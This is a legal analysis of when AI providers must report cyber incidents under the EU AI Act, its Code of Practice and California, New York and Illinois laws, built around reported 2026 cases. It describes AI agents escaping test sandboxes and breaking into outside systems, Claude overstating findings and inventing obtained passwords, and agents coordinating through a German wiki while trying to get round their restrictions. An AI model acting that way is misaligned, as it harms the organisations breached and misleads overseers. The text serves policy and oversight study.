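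Showing that a model caused a breach also requires evidence from the victims. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A transcript in which Claude reports a successful intrusion is therefore weak evidence that it happened. Anthropic said it had confirmed some of the intrusions, but did not publish evidence from the victims.

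The but-for test could give different answers for different victims. The group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, and a skilled team could have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, though probably fewer or more slowly. Material contribution is much easier to show, because even if Claude did only half as much of the work as Anthropic estimated, its part in the successful intrusions was far from trivial.

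## Which breaches must a provider report under EU law?

A provider that knows its model caused a breach may still not know whether the AI Act requires a report. The duty to report is clearest when the model is already on the EU market and the breach leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Lawyers disagree about most other breaches, including the best-known one, the Hugging Face breach. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still considered it unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

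### Can the Code add a category?

The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't mention cybersecurity. If a breach causes none of the four harms listed in that article (to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment), the Code seems to require a report that the Act does not.

The Code's text suggests that a breach is reportable even if it causes none of the Act's four harms. Its list of deadlines has a separate entry for breaches, alongside entries that correspond to those harms. If a breach also had to cause one of them, the separate entry would do little except change the deadline in some cases. The Commission favours the broad reading too. It approved the Code, and Fischer and Presta note that its guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

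The guidance from the Commission and the Code's drafters isn't binding. They can explain the Act but can't amend it, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning. The drafting history favours a narrow reading. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, covered any incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. The final law kept "leads" and dropped the rest. Stolen weights are dangerous mostly because of what the thief might do with them later, which the deleted words would have covered.

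Some breaches meet the definition through their effects. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges companies to respect it. When an agent copies customers' names and contact details, as ARTEX did at WorkOS, someone may have infringed the regulation, if it applies to the data. Article 3(49) does not require the infringer to be the provider. But a break-in alone may not be enough, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a data breach does not by itself prove that the victim's security was inadequate.

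The theft of private code or model weights is harder to fit into the definition of a serious incident. The most relevant harm is serious harm to property, but copying a file leaves the owner's file intact. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also suggests that EU lawmakers don't ordinarily regard data as property, because it lists destroyed or corrupted data separately from damaged property.

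Article 3(49) also refers to incidents involving "an AI system", while Article 55 imposes duties on the providers of models. Under the Act, a model is only a component and needs additions such as a user interface to become a system. On a strict reading, a model alone could never have a serious incident and the reporting duty in Article 55 would be close to meaningless, a kind of reading that courts try to avoid.

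The mismatch matters little for cyberattacks, because an agent is a model with tools and software around it, which makes it an AI system. But if somebody copies weights from a storage server, no AI system has malfunctioned, and none has to have been running. Exfiltration therefore has a weaker basis in the Act than cyberattacks do, even though the Code lists it first.

For signatories, the gap matters mainly for penalties. A signatory that does not report a breach breaks its commitment, and the Commission can stop accepting the Code as evidence that the company complies. But to fine the company for not reporting, the Commission would have to show that the Act itself required the report.

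Companies that didn't sign the Code, such as Meta, can dispute the extra category outright. This is a practical problem because one of Meta's models hacked another company during a security test. Non-signatories must still show by other means that they comply with Article 55, which would probably be hard for a company whose procedures ignored cybersecurity breaches.

### How grave is "serious"?

The Act sets no measure of seriousness. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to design reporting procedures.

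The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems offers some help by analogy. According to Freshfields, it uses a benchmark of 5% of the purchase price for property damage. For environmental harm, it considers the original condition of what was damaged and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The price benchmark works for a broken machine but is hard to apply to the four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents downloaded, because Hugging Face still has them and has lost only their secrecy.

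The guidance also gives a reason to set the threshold low. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities recognise harmful patterns and important risks, and regulators who hear only about catastrophes are warned late. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code asks for less detail about less severe incidents, so its drafters evidently expected some reports about fairly modest events.

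OpenAI may have set the threshold higher. Euractiv infers from what the company chose to report that it interprets the duty rather narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI also said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws in the RubyGems case, and a company that doubts the facts may not report an incident even if it accepts a low threshold.

The Hugging Face breach would be serious on almost any sensible cybersecurity scale, given how much access the agents gained. It is less obvious that the breach caused one of the Act's four harms, so a breach can be serious under the Code without being a serious incident under the Act.

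### Does a test count if the agent escapes?

Most of the known attacks happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. An agent that escapes its sandbox has left the simulated environment. But nobody set out to test it outside the sandbox, and breaking into someone else's servers is not its intended purpose. The definition fits planned trials much better, such as testing a medical system in a hospital.

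The Commission maintains that the Act can apply anyway, and has explained why in different ways. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. A Commission official gave a narrower account, which Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, the official said, but they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier likewise said that enforcement can begin in the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

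The lifecycle argument has some support in the text of the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and Recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development. The argument is strongest for models that eventually reach the market, because their providers have to look back at how they developed them.

The argument from escape is weaker, because the exemption depends on the type and timing of a company's activity, not on who gets hurt. An escape may show that the company ran its test badly, but it does not place the model on the market. The Commission's answer is sensible policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on the market, but it is harder to support from the text of the Act.

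Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament go further. They think the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected, The New Indian Express reports. One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator on the Act. The four had a reason to emphasise the gap, because they raised it while criticising the EU's decision to shelve separate AI liability rules. The Commission has called the Act "fully fit for purpose", which gives it a reason to play the gap down.

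A provider whose customers misuse a released model can't describe that misuse as testing before release. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for instance, the attackers used accounts on Anthropic's public service.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's release matters

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The release status of the two models is one good reason to accept both conclusions.

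The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when OpenAI ran the test, so the exemption should no longer have applied, assuming OpenAI had also released the model in the EU. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber filters, but the model still counted as released.

About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same share held among the roughly 700 that joined the attack, about 35 of those ran on it. The provider's duty to report would depend on whether these agents' actions led to the breach, at least indirectly, and whether the breach was a serious incident. Their share alone isn't enough to establish causation, because a single agent could contribute more than many others combined, for example by finding the right password.

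The research model, which did most of the work, is much harder to bring under the Act. The exemption for testing "prior to" release fits awkwardly with a model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, but the Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Read literally, these provisions would let a provider test an internal model indefinitely without having to report on it. Regulators would then hear least about the models that the public never sees, which may be the most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

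The Commission could also argue that the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol are a single model, which was already on the market. Under its guidelines for providers, later versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run count as one model. This argument depends on whether the two came from the same run. OpenAI describes them as similar in scale, which is consistent with a common origin but doesn't establish one.

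Whether OpenAI had a duty to report the breach may therefore depend heavily, and largely by chance, on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even though about 95% of the agents would have been the same and the breach might have gone just as far.

The exemption would apply even more oddly to Anthropic's three incidents, which all happened during the same kind of test for the same company, after the same misunderstanding had connected the models to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 was public, so the exemption should not apply to its attack on the company with the shared name. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, was available only to selected partners. The Act counts supplying a model for use on the EU market in the course of business as making it available there, so the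 exemption could depend on whether any partner was in the EU. The model that ran the wide scan was unreleased and is exempt on a literal reading.

The victim's location may also matter. Article 3(49) has no general territorial limit, but the Commission's argument about escaped models requires an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company with many European users, so such an effect is easy to argue. It would be harder to argue in another case Fischer and Presta describe, where an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then wrote to a general public inbox.

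### What companies told the AI Office

OpenAI almost certainly filed a formal report about the Hugging Face breach. At the end of July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents, Commission officials said they would see whether to follow up more formally, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. On 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but declined to say when (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but had sent no formal report about RubyGems, a contrast that strongly suggests the Hugging Face report was formal.

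A company can report a doubtful case to be safe, so OpenAI's report does not prove that it had to file one. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting such cases easier.

The opposite mistake, assuming that OpenAI broke the law, has been more common with RubyGems. Soares wrote that Brussels had admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report "required under the AI Act". Euractiv's opening sentence gives much the same impression. But the spokesperson had confirmed only that OpenAI had sent no formal report, not that it had broken the law.

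There are reasonable arguments for and against treating the incident as reportable. The reporting duty already applied in May 2026, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also ran code on another site's servers and tried to steal access keys. However, a four-day closure of registrations is hard to call an irreversible disruption, there is no evidence that the theft succeeded, and the exemption might apply if the agents ran on unreleased models.

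Soares reports that Google's Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. ABC Color reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. In some cases the agents also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

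OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), its officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, but it treated the wiki as a research finding about misalignment and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such findings. It later announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

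Hennis, a compliance consultant, finds that the wiki incident probably fits none of the harms in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and no published account identifies an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Harm to property is arguable, but messages on a dormant wiki fall well short of serious harm. He is probably right about the Act. The answer is less certain under the Code, because trying to exploit security flaws looks more like a cyberattack than adding pages to a public wiki does. Without a successful intrusion, the breach would still be hard to call serious.

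Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis takes Regnier's statement of 7 September to mean that it did, but Euractiv states that it did not. Hennis's interpretation is understandable because Regnier was answering questions about the wiki, but the words ABC Color quotes don't specify which incident the report concerned. Euractiv's account is better evidence because it is later and distinguishes between the three cases. Regnier probably meant the Hugging Face report.

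The table gives the reporting status of each case as far as it is publicly known.

| Case | Reported to the AI Office? | Main doubt about the duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, almost certainly formally | Main model unreleased; no obvious Article 3(49) harm |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, according to the Commission; form unclear | One model unreleased, one with limited access |
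| RubyGems | No formal report by 18 September | Degree of harm; release status of the models |
| German wiki | Apparently not | Little harm |
| Google's three companies | Unknown | Whether the exemption for testing applies |
| Meta's test | Unknown | Meta has not signed the Code |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Victim outside the EU |
| Epoch AI | Unknown | Attempts on private records, with no known success |
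| WorkOS | Unknown | Which company's model ARTEX used |

### Near misses

The Act doesn't mention near misses, in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. They would have been reportable under the 2021 proposal, which included the words "might have led", but lawmakers removed that wording. The Code doesn't require a separate report about near misses, but it expects providers to keep track of them.

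Hennis identifies three measures in the Code that refer to near misses. A provider should consider near misses when it identifies risks. If they suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the provider should reassess its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks. Near misses can also be a reason to update the Model Report, in which the provider explains to the AI Office how it has assessed a particular model. The Code also has a fourth reference, which Hennis misses. According to act legal, reports on serious incidents should include related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

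The AI Office may therefore hear of a near miss through an updated document or after a related incident. If the provider sees no reason to change anything, the Office may never hear of the near miss.

In the earlier message board incident, OpenAI's agents took over an internal software service a week before they took data from Hugging Face. A prompt report of that incident might have led someone outside the company to ask whether the tests should resume. For comparison, EU aviation law requires pilots and others to report certain near-collisions even if nobody is hurt.

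A duty to report near misses could produce too many reports. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and a broad reading of "near miss" would include an agent that probes the edge of its sandbox without getting out. A duty to report only agents that gain unauthorised control of a system would be easier to manage.

It is also hard to distinguish a near miss from a breach inside a provider's own network. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is not limited to attacks on other organisations, so the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July could qualify. It would also count as exfiltration if the agents had gained access to stored weights.

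### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers have included information requests, access to models and recalls. The Commission can also require corrective measures, according to the law firm WSGR, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

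Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He says an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a single fine.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers are meant to escalate, beginning with requests for information under Article 91. A provider that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine for that alone. Requests are therefore useful when it is unclear whether a provider had to report an incident. The Commission can ask OpenAI what happened at RubyGems without first proving that OpenAI had to report it, though a company could object to questions about a test it considers exempt.

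The AI Office can also learn about breaches from sources other than providers. It has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, which matters because the best evidence is usually inside the company. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, but victims who don't build on the model cannot.

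Staffing may limit how much of this the AI Office can do. The Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers this far too few for the risks involved. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It also reported that the Commission could interview companies' staff during investigations.

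### The Commission's requests so far

On 1 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the first requests to providers of the most advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, these requests covered security, external evaluation, monitoring after release, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

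Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Constantin, citing the same report, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that it is not publicly known whether the two companies received simple requests or formal decisions, and that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty.

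"Investigating" may overstate what had happened. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations are also possible. By then the companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

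On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had occurred, and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

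## What must the report say, and how soon?

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, however long ago the breach took place. Providers that haven't signed the Code have only the Act's wording to follow, though the Commission would probably look to the Code's deadlines when judging whether a delay was undue.

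### Four deadlines

Commitment 9 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a deadline for each kind of consequence. The table shows the deadlines for a provider that learns on 20 July that its model was involved in an incident.

| Time limit | What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 22 July |
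| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight exfiltration and cyberattacks | 25 July |
| 10 days | A person's death | 30 July |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 4 August |

If an incident has several of these consequences, the earliest deadline matters most. If the breach also disrupted a power grid seriously and irreversibly, the first report would be due on 22 July instead of 25 July.

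Two days is not long to find out whether a disruption is irreversible. The Code allows for suspicion about whether the model caused the disruption, but not about how severe the disruption is. A provider might also learn of the breach on 20 July but not learn of the damage to the grid until 24 July. On a literal reading, it would already be two days late. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. This would be a reasonable case for the exception if the provider reported as soon as it learned of the damage.

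The Code appears to mean calendar days, because it specifies "business days" for some other deadlines but not for these. 25 July 2026 was a Saturday, so a cautious provider would have reported by Friday 24 July.

Some incidents fit none of the rows. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no concrete harm.

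The table includes weight theft, but the wording fits it awkwardly. The deadline applies if the model's "involvement" led to the breach, and the model plays no active part when a person copies its weights from a server. The Code's definition of exfiltration expressly includes outsiders, so its drafters can't have meant to exclude ordinary theft. The sensible reading is that the five-day deadline starts when the provider learns that someone has gained unauthorised access to the weights.

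### What the first report contains

The first report must give seven kinds of information, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

- the dates when the incident started and ended, or the best estimate of them;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to the incident;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do in response;
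- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

Two more items can wait for later reports. One is a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related pattern the provider has found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

A provider can feasibly report within five days because it can note what information is missing and give less detail about less severe incidents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could presumably have named the victim and the two models by 25 July 2026, although it didn't publish its technical report until late August.

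Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines so that companies can concentrate on containing the damage. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice followed by a fuller account. If the provider knows little, its first report under the Code can be almost as simple. The Code sets the same five-day deadline for an attack that is still under way as for one that ended months ago. A short deadline is easier to justify for the ongoing attack, because the authorities may be able to warn other potential victims.

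The provider only has to describe the material on its model's involvement, so the AI Office may learn that transcripts exist without receiving them. It can then formally request them. If the provider's response is insufficient, the Office may run its own tests on the model under Article 92 of the Act, according to Mondaq.

The required items suit a cyberattack by an agent better than a theft of weights. If an employee copies the files, no model output led to the incident, and the root cause is probably a failure of access control. The end date is also ambiguous, because the copying may end within hours but the thief keeps the copy.

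### Updates and the final report

Until an incident is resolved, the provider must update its report at least every four weeks and add any further information that is available. In the example, a provider that sends its first report on 25 July must send an update by 22 August. If it resolves the incident on 1 September, it doesn't need to send the next update, due by 19 September. It must send a final report with all nine items within 60 days of the resolution, by 31 October.

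If the root cause analysis isn't ready for the August update, the provider can send it to the AI Office as late as 31 October, 103 days after learning of its model's involvement. By then the provider may have released another model with the same fault.

The provider has some control over this timetable, because the Code's glossary counts an incident as "resolved" once the provider has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A theft of weights can therefore count as resolved while the thief still has them. This is practical, since a provider would otherwise have to send an update every four weeks indefinitely, but a final report does not show that the danger has passed.

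Signatories may combine similar incidents in one set of reports if they meet the deadlines for the first incident. Anthropic's three incidents seem to suit this, since the company found them all on the same day in one audit. But read literally, the rule covers incidents that "occur" within the reporting period, and the earliest of Anthropic's dated back to April.

A signatory must keep the relevant information it gathers for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. If the provider in the example writes its final report on 31 October 2026, it must keep the report until at least 31 October 2031.

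### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) says the template is available as a PDF and a Word file and is meant to make reporting more consistent and transparent.

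The law firm act legal says one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. The European Commission's separate draft template for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has such a field. It also has fields for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when the company became aware that it was reportable.

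Those dates matter because none of the Code's nine items is the date on which the provider became aware of its model's involvement. If the template for general-purpose models includes only the nine items, the AI Office can't tell from a completed form whether the report was on time and would have to ask the provider.

### Why the count starts with awareness

In the Hugging Face breach, agents first extracted data on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the breach was reportable and a probable link counts as awareness, the first report was due on 25 July, two weeks after the first extraction. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July, so its first report would be due on 29 July, about three months after the earliest incident.

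If the five days had started with the breach, OpenAI's deadline would have been 16 July, four days before it traced the attack to its own agents. A company can't report its model's role in an incident before learning of it, so the Code's drafters had a good reason to start the five days when the company finds out.

The trouble is that a provider has no deadline until it learns of an incident, and a provider that doesn't look for incidents learns of them late or never. Providers that monitor thoroughly will therefore have more deadlines to meet and more incidents to explain. TNW makes a similar criticism about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, saying that outside researchers found the activity and that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office's had caught it.

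The Code also doesn't specify whose awareness counts. Providers must make senior executives responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, but the first person to notice an incident is more likely to be an engineer on call. If the five days start only when an executive hears about it, a slow internal process can delay the deadline. A company generally can't escape a legal duty by keeping its managers uninformed, so it is safer for a provider to count from when an employee first noticed the incident.

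The public record doesn't show when OpenAI sent its formal report. Officials quoted by The Indian Express said OpenAI told the Commission about the breach before announcing its agents' role on 21 July. If so, it made contact well within five days, but that contact may not have been a first report with the seven required items.

### Duties to look for incidents

The Code partly makes up for this weakness by requiring signatories to look for incidents. A signatory must monitor its models after release and consider the Code's example methods for tracking incidents, which include collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. It must also review outside sources such as media and police reports.

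These duties could have helped in the RubyGems attack. A provider watching software repositories and the news in May 2026 would have had a decent chance of noticing "oai" in the package names and searching its own records.

But the Code leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. Signatories only have to "consider" the example methods, and the Code doesn't specify how often they must search or how much of their activity they must cover. They commit to devoting resources appropriate to the severity of an incident and their model's degree of involvement, but they can't know either until they have found the incident.

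The glossary defines post-market monitoring as starting when a model reaches the market, so it also doesn't cover unreleased models, such as the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But Commitment 9 itself applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and a signatory could use the same methods on its internal tests. That would be sensible, because most of the known attacks began in such tests.

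Other people may notice an incident first, so signatories must make it easier for users, companies that build on the model and other third parties to report what they know. They do this by telling them about any direct channels to the provider or the authorities. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page, for example, has a form for requesting model documentation or complaining about copyright, but it directs anyone with a security incident to send an encrypted report under the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The owner of a small website who finds strange traffic in the logs may not know how to do that, or which provider to contact.

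Officials can also use the AI Office's whistleblower channel to ask a company's insiders follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security.

The Code also requires signatories to keep records before an incident occurs, but this only partly solves the problem. The five-year rule covers relevant information that a signatory has gathered for incident reporting, not every test transcript, and a provider may not know which transcripts are relevant until an incident is discovered.

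A provider that barely monitors for breaches can therefore avoid the five-day deadline, but it may still be breaking its commitment to monitor. The Commission could pursue that failure without establishing when the provider became aware of a particular breach.

### How reports are protected

The Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover incident reports, which can contain trade secrets, details of weaknesses that have not yet been fixed, and information about victims.

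A signatory may also redact a report, but only as far as other EU law requires, for instance to protect personal data. It can't remove a passage just because it is commercially sensitive or embarrassing. The Code lets providers redact Model Reports where a national security law requires it, but Commitment 9 has no such exception for incident reports. An American company could therefore face conflicting requirements if its government classified details of an attack.

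Act legal compares the principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing to data protection law, where notifying the authorities of a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The principle doesn't give providers immunity, because the Commission can still follow up on the facts in a report, and a provider's description of its own failed safeguards gives it a useful starting point.

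Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality agreement. This could matter a great deal for AI incidents, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face are all American companies.

### What the public doesn't see

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it has no such requirement for incident reports. The public may therefore not know that a report exists, when the provider sent it or what it contains. According to TNW, Commission spokesperson Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's report was precise about them.

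In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what they still wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach: how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. A complete report under the Code should give the AI Office most of these answers. The public got many of them only because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators in. A company that publishes less can avoid much of this scrutiny, so relying on voluntary disclosure puts the more open companies at a disadvantage.

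A first report may be wrong, and it may describe a vulnerability that other attackers could use, so there are good reasons not to publish it immediately. Those reasons weaken once the provider has fixed the vulnerability and sent its final report. The Code already lets signatories remove sensitive details from their published summaries of Model Reports, and the same approach would work for resolved incidents.

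Commitment 9 doesn't require a signatory to tell the victim. A signatory could send the AI Office a complete report on time while the organisation its agents attacked still doesn't know who was responsible.

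## What do US state laws and general cybersecurity rules require?

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The category that deals with model weights covers a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. General cybersecurity laws often have lower thresholds, but they mostly bind the organisation whose systems were breached, and they don't expressly require it to state whether an AI model was responsible.

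### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defined the term first. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a public archive of AI laws, lists four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
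- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four categories. So does Illinois's SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

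A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute sets the property threshold at $1 billion, although Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports it as $1 million.

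If a spy copied the weights of a leading model and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it under the weights category. The developer could have to report it later if someone used the copy to injure people, but might never find out that this had happened.

A model's self-exfiltration might also be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk. The model would be evading its developer's control, and all three laws count intangible property, so a regulator could argue that losing exclusive possession of weights worth more than $1 billion was such a harm. The argument is weak, because the developer would still have its own copy and the laws don't count a fall in a company's share value as damage. It fails if a human stole the weights, since the model would have done nothing.

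SB 53's section on whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property or causes its loss. That definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't extend the developer's duty to report.

Unlike the AI Act, the state laws have no exemption for testing before release. Their reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. OpenAI's unreleased research model, which is hard to bring under the EU rules, would be covered if its training used enough compute.

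### How the requirement of harm got in

The requirement of actual harm was a political compromise. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that the bill's supporters made to address opposition. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

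The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of RAISE, would have made theft, unauthorised access, accidental release or "escape" of weights reportable even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The same condition would have applied when a model autonomously did something that no user had requested, or when important controls failed. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted this version much more easily. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

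The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It brought the law closer to California's SB 53, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes two remaining differences in scope. New York exempts academic institutions, and its law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 does not expressly include.

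### Deadlines and penalties

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

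The reporting deadlines also start at different points. Because the definition is so complicated, a California developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide the event is one. In Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay. New York's law mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief but doesn't specify which applies if they fall on different days.

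The reports can be very short. They need the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers don't have to provide a root cause analysis or a final report, both of which the EU's Code requires.

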